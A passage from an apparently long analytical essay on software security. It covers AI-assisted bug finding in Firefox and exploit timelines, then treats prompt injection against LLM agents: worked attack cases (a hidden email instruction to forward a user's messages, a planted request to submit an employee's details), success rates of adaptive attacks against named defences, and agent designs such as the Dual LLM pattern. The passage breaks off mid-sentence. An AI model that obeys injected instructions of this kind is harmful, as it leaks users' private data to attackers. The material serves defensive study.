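The argument for redesign depends partly on how many flaws people fail to find. In the earlier calculation, searchers had to find about 99.3% of the mistakes to have a 50% chance of leaving none in the codebase. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that AI had brought that success rate within reach. It wrote that "the defects are finite" and predicted that defenders will be able to find them all.

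Browser makers have long relied on automated techniques such as fuzzing, which miss bugs that an expert can find by reading the code. Experts are scarce, so a defender can't have them read everything, but an attacker can pay one to spend months looking for a single bug. If a model can find whatever an expert can, the defender can search the whole browser cheaply and fix the bugs before an attacker finds them.

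Mozilla had not found any kind of vulnerability that people could discover but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't. The model also hadn't found any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, so Mozilla doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of flaw. Mozilla adds in a footnote that this depends on people still being able to understand the code, which could change as AI writes more of it.

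### Hundreds of fixes in a month

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at Anthropic began by having an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, search Firefox's JavaScript engine. It reported a use-after-free bug within 20 minutes. By the time the team had checked and submitted that bug, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

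Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* counts 423 security fixes in April, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 423 include those 271, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 that Mozilla found itself, about two-thirds of them with AI.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal browsing could trigger the bug, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. Mozilla bases its ratings on symptoms such as the use of freed memory, and generally doesn't build exploits to check whether a bug is exploitable. An attacker would usually need to combine several of these bugs to take over a computer.

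Some of the bugs were old, including one that had been in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, for 20 years. In that bug, a table of data could move to a new block of memory while other code still had a pointer into the old one, the same mistake that Rust's compiler rejects in the `scores` example. Old C++ code seems to have contained more flaws than Google's 2.5-year estimate of their average lifetime implied.

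### Confirming a bug by running it

Mozilla had tried using earlier models, such as GPT-4, to read risky code and list suspected flaws. Too many of the reported flaws were false, and engineers had to spend time dismissing each one.

The new pipeline makes the model demonstrate the bug. It gives an agent one file, says the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case. The agent forms a theory, writes an input that should trigger the flaw, and runs it. If the input doesn't trigger the flaw, the agent can revise the theory or drop it. One successful test exploited the way Firefox handles table cells that span many rows. It added more than 65,535 rows, the most that a 16-bit field in the layout code could count, and the field overflowed. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

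For sandbox escapes, the agent may also change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandboxed process. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process with another bug.

Many copies of the agent work in parallel on separate virtual machines. The pipeline then removes duplicate findings and passes the rest to engineers. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Anthropic's team recommends testing the patches by rerunning the original test case to check that the bug is gone, then running the browser's test suite to check that nothing else has broken.

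The method suits memory errors particularly well because a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect them automatically. But a missing permission check may not cause a crash. If the agent finds nothing in a file, the file may have no bugs, or it may contain a bug that is too hard for that model to find.

### Frozen prototypes and faulty sandboxes

The agents' failures are also informative. When a JavaScript object lacks a property, JavaScript looks for it on a shared object called the prototype. Suppose a program checks `request.isTrusted` on a request without that property. An attacker who can add `isTrusted` to the prototype changes the result for every object that shares the prototype and has no `isTrusted` of its own. Researchers had used this technique, called prototype pollution, several times to escape Firefox's sandbox by attacking JavaScript in the privileged parent process.

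Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing those reports one at a time. Code in the parent process can no longer change the prototypes. Mozilla's engineers saw many attempts to escape by this route in the agents' logs, and the frozen prototypes had blocked all of them. This is unusually direct evidence for an architectural response, because the same agents were finding hundreds of other bugs in the same browser. However, Mozilla doesn't say how many attempts there were, and a later model might find a way round. Mozilla could make the change because it controls the code in the parent process. It couldn't freeze prototypes on every web page without breaking sites that modify them.

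Other isolation code did fail. RLBox confines third-party libraries inside a Firefox process, and Firefox has to check any value that comes out of a confined library. The agents found a gap in that check and escaped through it. They also found that a sandboxed process could send its parent a specially chosen number that would be treated as a pointer to an object. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a similar problem in Chrome, a sandbox escape more than 13 years old that could make the browser read local files. A sandbox's own code is part of the trusted computing base, so browser makers have to keep patching it too.

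### Are the bugs running out?

Mozilla's argument needs the search to outpace the arrival of new flaws. Let *a* be the number of flaws that developers add each month and *f* the fraction of existing flaws that searchers find and fix each month. The number of flaws in the software then settles at

*S* = *a* / *f*.

Suppose developers add 25 flaws a month and searchers fix one-thirtieth of the existing flaws each month, so that a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. Fixes match additions when the software contains 750 flaws. If AI then makes the search ten times as effective, fixes jump to 250 a month, fall to about 55 a month after six months, and eventually return to 25, with 75 flaws remaining. That is 90% fewer flaws, but reaching zero would require developers to stop adding them. Safer languages reduce the number added, as does catching mistakes before they enter the shared code. Mozilla planned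 to catch them by scanning each change as it arrives.

The number of Firefox security fixes has not yet fallen in that way. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October, lists many use-after-free bugs and several sandbox escapes. Firefox 159 followed two weeks later with 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That is about 12 fixes a day, compared with 14 a day in April and fewer than one a day in 2025. One release is a small sample, but Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025.

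New models keep finding bugs, too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla rated them high severity. They may have been old bugs that earlier models missed or new ones that developers had added since. We can't tell which from the number of fixes, but knowing the age of each bug would help.

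Published counts of CVE records are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* notes that Firefox 150's advisory had only 41 entries because Mozilla grouped many bugs under a few CVE numbers. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate entry for each bug, which raises the count without any change in the code. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) adds that software makers don't have to publish CVE records for flaws they find themselves.

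The work also takes a lot of engineering effort. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier, and that Chrome fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in June. Mozilla and Google have the resources to do this. The defects may well be finite, as Mozilla says, but the public figures don't show how many are left after about nine months of searching.

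### When a fix reveals the flaw

Finding a bug first helps only if the fix reaches users before an attacker exploits the bug. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before most users have it and work backwards to the flaw.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment at the research organisation Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, it built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer without a click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the whole project. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a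 second, unpublished vulnerability to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that vulnerability in Firefox 159. Similar attempts on Chrome failed at about the same total cost, but the researchers don't think this shows that Chrome is safe from better models.

In March, by contrast, Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox bugs in only two cases out of several hundred runs, and only with the sandbox removed. Ben Asher and colleagues warned then that models were unlikely to stay weak at writing exploits.

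Mozilla has halved its release cycle, moved to weekly updates and started keeping the tests for each fix secret until the update ships. An attacker normally needs one bug to run code in a page's process and another to escape the sandbox, so Mozilla also plans to stagger its fixes to avoid revealing both kinds at once. This plan depends on the browser having separate layers of defence, and Antipov reports no start date for it. Even a prompt release doesn't protect every user immediately, because Chrome, for example, applies an update only when the user restarts it.

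Defenders with early access to the best models do have a head start. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This head start helps teams that can search and patch their software within half a year, but it may not help those that have no access to the best models or can't keep up with the bug reports.

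### Attacks across the industry

Exploitation has increased, but the wider data do not show a flood of attacks. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google's researchers recorded attacks on 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month, up from 11 a month in 2025. Disclosures grew faster, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers used only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The researchers think most of the increase in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an attack.

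VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, uses a broader count and found 495 in the first half of 2026. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But the share of listed flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, which is consistent with defenders finding more flaws first. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, roughly the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity thinks AI is helping defenders more than attackers for now.

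*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the following quarter that look much worse. The main figure, 71%, is hard to reconcile with a median of 80 days unless the two companies count different flaws or measure from different starting points. Neither figure alone is enough to determine how long a defender has.

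A campaign in late August shows what can happen to organisations that patch slowly. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe one person directing a few hundred AI agents against a print-management server. The agents wrote exploits for two bugs that had been public for four days, and went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools.

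Organisations need to patch faster, but many are slowing down. Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management tools, found that organisations took longer to patch flaws that attackers were known to use, as the number of urgent flaws grew. Hurrying also carries risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects AI-found bugs to cause more outages, according to Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella at DealBook*.

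### Where patching could be enough

The case for patching is strongest for memory corruption in software like Firefox, because automated tools can detect the error, engineers know how to correct it, and updates reach most users quickly. Writing new code in Rust still helps, because it leaves fewer flaws to find.

SQL injection and cross-site scripting also come from code that somebody can correct, so AI should make them easier to find and fix. But many of the recorded flaws are in small products such as WordPress plug-ins. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list. If a plug-in's author has stopped maintaining it, an AI tool can find the flaw and even write the patch, but nobody will release the patch, and publishing the flaw might help only attackers.

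AI could help find kernel code that is vulnerable to Spectre. This would speed up the patching that developers already do, but it would not change the processor that causes the leak.

Prompt injection can't be repaired even that way. An AI tester could write thousands of CVs that fool the recruitment system David C imagines, and none would lead its developers to a faulty line of code.

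## Is prompt injection the same kind of flaw?

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and a stranger's email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The agent has to read the email to summarise it. If the model treats the hidden instructions as a request, it uses its email tool to send the messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses this example and adds that the attacker needn't choose a victim. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and it can work on any agent that summarises them. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed.

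In 2025, security researchers demonstrated an attack of this kind on ChatGPT and reported it to OpenAI. The attack was an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Among ordinary tasks, it included instructions for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to an outside website, along with a claim that the assistant had permission to do this. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked 50% of the time in tests where the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process.

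### The likeness to SQL injection, and its limits

When Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). In both cases, a program joins the developer's text to an outsider's text and passes the result to something that acts on it. The outsider's text was a token on the password-reset page, and it is a CV in the recruitment system.

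Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting because in all of them commands and data share a channel. They also mention old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice. Callers could forge the tones until the industry moved them to a separate channel. The paper concludes from the older software flaws that "detection lost and structure won", which fits what happened to SQL blocklists and Chrome's XSS Auditor.

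David C accepts that the two flaws are similar but considers the comparison dangerous, because it suggests that prompt injection has an equally complete fix. A database can parse a query before the visitor's input arrives, but a model has no such step. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around the email, and AI companies can train models to respect them. But the markers are also tokens that influence the prediction, and nothing in the model guarantees that the text inside them won't change what the agent does. The email also has to influence the output for the model to summarise it.

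Predicting tokens doesn't by itself rule out a boundary between instructions and data. A computer's memory also holds only numbers, and processors would run any of them as instructions until their makers added non-executable memory. To build a similar boundary into a model, designers would need an exact definition of a command in ordinary language. SQL's grammar defines commands exactly, but English has no such grammar. "The invoice is due on Friday" could be a fact to summarize or a request to pay.

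Zverev and colleagues found that the models they tested did not usefully separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixed this. Narisetty and colleagues cite these measurements and treat the failure as a structural fact about models. The measurements support that view for the models tested but can't rule out a different design that would work, so David C's more cautious claim that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated seems about right.

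### Planning for a model that attackers can fool

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of looking for a cure for code injection. An ordinary confused deputy is a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its powers, and programmers can repair it. David C thinks a language model can't be repaired this way, so designers have to make attacks less likely and less harmful.

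In this approach, designers assume that a successful attacker can do the worst that the model's tools allow. An agent that can only look up the weather is fairly safe, even if it is easily fooled. An agent that can change payroll records may be too dangerous to build, and David C says that an LLM may be a poor choice where the remaining risk is unacceptable. For other systems, the advice is to limit the agent's actions with ordinary code and to log its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls may reveal them early.

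OpenAI reaches a similar position by comparing prompt injection with social engineering, the manipulation of people. Early attacks could be as simple as adding a command to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring bare commands, attackers began to use plausible stories and false claims of authority. A filter that screens incoming text then has to detect lies, often without the necessary context. For example, an email saying that the compliance team has approved a data transfer may contain no suspicious words, and it is dangerous only if the team never approved the transfer.

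Companies already deal with this problem among their staff. A customer-service worker who can issue refunds will meet customers who lie, so the company trains the worker but also caps refunds in its software. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a person in the same job would have. ChatGPT, for instance, detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before that point because the model refuses.

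The comparison with staff explains how models can keep improving and still be fooled, but it understates the attacker's advantage of scale. Employees differ from one another, and one who spots a fraud can warn the rest. Copies of a model behave much alike, so an attacker can test messages privately on the same product until one works, then send it to thousands of users. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, but even a rare mistake could recur across many users at once.

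### Defences inside the model

Many developers have nevertheless tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. The simplest techniques change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model is less likely to lose track of it.

Other developers train the model to resist prompt injection. They show it examples of injected text and reward it for continuing the user's task, or teach it to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over anything a tool returns.

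Detectors are separate models, usually much smaller, that classify text as safe or malicious before the main model acts on it. Some defences use a hidden test instead. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains an injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection.

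The best case for these defences is that developers can add most of them without redesigning the agent or taking away its tools, and that they still work on open-ended tasks for which nobody could write a complete list of permitted actions. They stop many careless attackers and force skilled ones to make more attempts, which gives the operator more chances to notice the attack.

### Twelve defences tested again

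Developers had usually tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the defences with adaptive attacks instead, which are designed or optimised against a specific defence. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave automated attackers feedback on their attempts and a large computing budget. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

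They tested twelve defences. Two were mainly meant to stop users from getting harmful content out of a model, and the attacks succeeded against these 98% and 100% of the time. These are the results for the ten aimed at prompt injection:

| Defence | Type | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marked text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
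| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

The defenses had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. The attacks included in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted prompt injections, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

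On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Combining several detectors did not solve this. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a way to stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

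The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each test followed the original developers' methods. They also don't measure how much effort a real attack would take, because the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, a defence that works outside the model, so they had some stake in the result. But Jia and colleagues found much the same in separate tests, cited by Narisetty and colleagues. Adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time against StruQ on one benchmark, and 46% to 88% of the time against a related defence, SecAlign.

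Training may still help. In image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks also failed, but models became meaningfully more robust when their developers generated new attacks against them throughout training. This improvement was limited to the kinds of attack used in training.

### Why repetition matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes these attacks as "very strong" and reports success rates as high as 92% against rival models. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6% when the attacker had ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred.

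If each attempt had the same independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

With *q* at 4.7%, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that an attacker has a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of situations and no chance in the rest:

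| Attempts | Measured | Same chance everywhere | Two kinds of situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column fits so well partly because it has two adjustable numbers for only three results, and the "safe" situations could just need more than a hundred attempts. But it shows how an average can mislead. In this example, a hundred attempts are nearly certain to breach some companies and pose almost no risk to the others. The 63% average doesn't match the risk any company faces, and a company can't use it to work out which group it is in.

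Test results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, varied in this way. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

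Repetition doesn't help an attacker against a correctly bound SQL parameter, because every attempt fails for the same reason. Against a model, even a low success rate matters if the attacker can reach enough people. If an injected email works 0.1% of the time, sending it to 100,000 inboxes that agents read would compromise about 100 of them.

### How robust are newer models?

Models have become much harder to fool with known attacks. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

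OpenAI's models also resist most attacks, though less well when the attack is in material the agent has to use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by its user and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with a model it had trained to find such weaknesses.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* raised the possibility of a solution after Anthropic's model did well in testing. None of the attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but in Gray Swan's general test, 2.0% of attackers got through within 15 attempts. That figure was 4.8% when Anthropic reported on the same model in September 2026, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks. Some of the testing conditions had changed too, so the new attacks may not explain the whole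 increase.

A better attacker made a far larger difference. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. In September, Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
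|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The probes are detectors that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. Even with them, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real attacks because Shade had practised on the same scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts may attract attention.

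All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test went through an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives requests when a safety filter detects content related to hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Fable 5.1 may be far more robust than its predecessors, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Gray Swan also trained the earlier Shade against older Claude models. If it trained the stronger Shade the same way, nobody has yet tested Fable 5.1 against an attacker trained on it.

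In web browsing, Anthropic found no successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios when it combined the probes with a second filter that checks the agent's actions. Without those safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. Zero out of 110 is a good result, but attackers could still plausibly succeed in 2% of such scenarios. Anthropic also developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7, not against the new combination of safeguards.

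Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Given Opus 5's 90.93%, "as well or better" covers a wide range. Models are still becoming more robust, and an ordinary user of a protected browser agent is much safer than a year ago, but the tests don't show that a determined attacker will run out of attacks that work.

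### Comparison with the four older classes

The older flaws differ among themselves in how well designers could define and enforce a safe boundary:

| Class | Is there an exact rule to enforce? | What can enforce it? | Does normal use need the dangerous behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes, from SQL's grammar | The database and the compiler | Rarely |
| Cross-site scripting | Yes, from the grammars of HTML and JavaScript | Templates, types and the browser | Sometimes |
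| Memory corruption | Yes, from rules on valid memory access | The compiler, runtime checks and hardware | No |
| Speculative leaks | For results, but not for timing | Separate processes, imperfectly | Yes, for speed |
| Prompt injection | No | Nothing inside current models; code outside can limit actions | Yes |

Kern's method requires wrapping the model in a module that guarantees its input is safe. A programmer can't write that module because English has no formal grammar that a program could use to check whether an email has changed the agent's instructions.

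Code outside the model can still enforce exact rules about tools, such as a ban on emailing strangers. Such rules don't help when the harm lies in the model's answer. If a hidden line in a CV causes a recruitment system to give the candidate a high score, the score looks like any other, and the code has no forbidden action to block.

The hardest difference to design around is that agents often need to follow instructions in the material they read. A shop never needs to run a customer's name as SQL. Some programs do need to run user input as SQL, such as a data-analysis tool that runs its users' queries, but these were few enough for Google to review individually. In contrast, a coding agent has to follow the set-up instructions in a project's files, and a user may tell an assistant to do whatever a landlord asks in an email. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data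 would have to decide which instructions the landlord has the authority to give.

Prompt injection is closer to Spectre than to SQL injection in that the cause of the flaw is also what makes the system useful. Chrome's developers could respond to Spectre by giving each site its own process, but an agent is harder to divide this way because people often want it to use a stranger's email and their own private files in the same task.

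## Does privilege separation protect LLM agents?

People use OpenSSH to log in to computers over the internet. Its server needs the powers of the superuser, the account with full control of a Unix machine, to check passwords, sign messages with the machine's private key and open a terminal for each user. It also has to decrypt, decompress and interpret whatever strangers send it. When one process did both jobs, a single memory error could let a stranger take full control of the machine.

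*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting that process into a small privileged monitor and an unprivileged worker. The worker handles all the network traffic. It runs under an account with no special rights, and the only directory it can reach is empty and read-only. When it needs something privileged, it asks the monitor. For example, the worker never holds the private key but can ask the monitor to sign something with it. The worker also passes the visitor's password to the monitor, which checks it and remembers the result, so an attacker who takes over the worker can't just claim that the login succeeded. The monitor also tracks each login's progress. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

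After the split, 75% of OpenSSH's own code ran without privileges. Including the libraries it relied on, the share was about two-thirds. The developers changed about 2% of the existing lines and added about 3,000 new ones. Logging in took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767.

Provos and colleagues then reviewed five flaws that had let attackers become superuser, and found that the split would have contained all of them. Three of the flaws needed no login, and with the split an attacker using them would have controlled only the powerless worker. The other two would have given logged-in users no new powers. One of the five was in zlib, a compression library, so nobody could have found it by checking OpenSSH's own code. The review covered known flaws rather than counting attacks stopped, and it assumed that an attacker controlling the worker can't exploit a flaw in the kernel. OpenSSH now has privilege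 separation on by default.

### Chrome's sandbox and the Rule of 2

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a similar split in Chrome's original design. A sandboxed rendering engine interprets web pages, and a privileged "browser kernel" handles files, passwords and the network. The browser kernel downloads a site's shortcut icon but leaves even that for the rendering engine to decode, and gets back plain pixels.

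To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues worked out where 129 flaws disclosed over a year in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari would have occurred in Chrome's design. The sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 (about 70%) of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel. Eight of those came from passing badly checked values to the operating system, and more sandboxing would not have helped with them. The design protected the user's files, but a hijacked rendering engine could still read every site's cookies until Site Isolation separated the sites.

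Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. A C++ program that decodes pictures from the internet must run in a sandbox, while one written in a memory-safe language may run with more privileges. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that breaks the rule, but some old code still does. On Windows, for instance, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default. Chromium's developers say that starting another process sometimes takes too many resources, which has kept some features from shipping.

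Privilege separation worked in these programs because the worker needed few powers and its interface to the privileged part was narrow. The login protocol determines which requests can be legitimate and in what order, so the monitor can reject the rest. A bitmap contains only pixels and their dimensions, so it can't carry a command for the browser to open a file.

### Splitting an agent in two

In an agent, the exposed part is the model that reads outside text. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and warn against using models to clean data. Taking away that model's tools is easy, but limiting what it can pass on is harder, because models normally answer in English, and an English answer can carry the attacker's instructions to whichever model reads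 it next.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way round this. A privileged model has the tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, passes material between them. Suppose a user asks for the action items in Julia's latest email to go on a to-do list:

1. The privileged model reads the request and tells the orchestrator to fetch the email.
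2. The orchestrator stores the email's text under the name `$EMAIL` and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a list of the action items in `$EMAIL`.
4. The orchestrator sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$ITEMS`.
5. The privileged model calls the to-do tool with `$ITEMS` as the text to add.
6. The orchestrator replaces the name with the stored text and runs the call.

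If the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's messages, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The design resembles a parameterised query, because the privileged model chooses the command without seeing the value. But the attacker can still choose the value, for instance by adding a task to pay a false invoice.

An attacker's control over a value hidden from the privileged model matters more when that value decides where something goes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a quarantined model that finds an email address in a document and a privileged model that sends a message to that address without seeing it. An attacker who wrote the document could supply the address. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and said it was addressed by CaMeL, a design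 that also checks where values may go.

### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six design patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to guarantee this with current models, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do.

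| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if it is in the user's own request | Any use of the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned call | Changing the plan after reading |
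| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Comparing documents or returning free text |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles only names | Falsify the hidden values | Planning that depends on those values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before the program handles any untrusted data | Falsify values in the program | Responding to anything the program did not foresee |
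| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | Influence the query, or attack through the data it returns | Answers that depend on details of the request |

The second pattern works like control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program can jump but not what data it uses. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or another tool call, but it can rewrite the whole message, so the boss receives the attacker's text from the user's address.

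Map-reduce narrows the interface further. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly counted as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same thing by sending a fake invoice. If David C's imagined recruitment system worked this way, a hidden line in a CV could raise that candidate's score but not lower anyone else's.

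Context minimisation is meant to stop attacks by the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a search for current offers, then removes the customer's message, including the instructions, from the model's context before the model writes a reply with a price.

### Letting the authors' permissions decide

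Another approach lets the agent read anything but reduces its powers according to who wrote the text, following the rule that David C took from Willison and Bista. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, make this into an exact check by a program outside the model. For each proposed action *a*, the program looks up *D*(*a*), the set of people whose text influenced it. It allows the action only if

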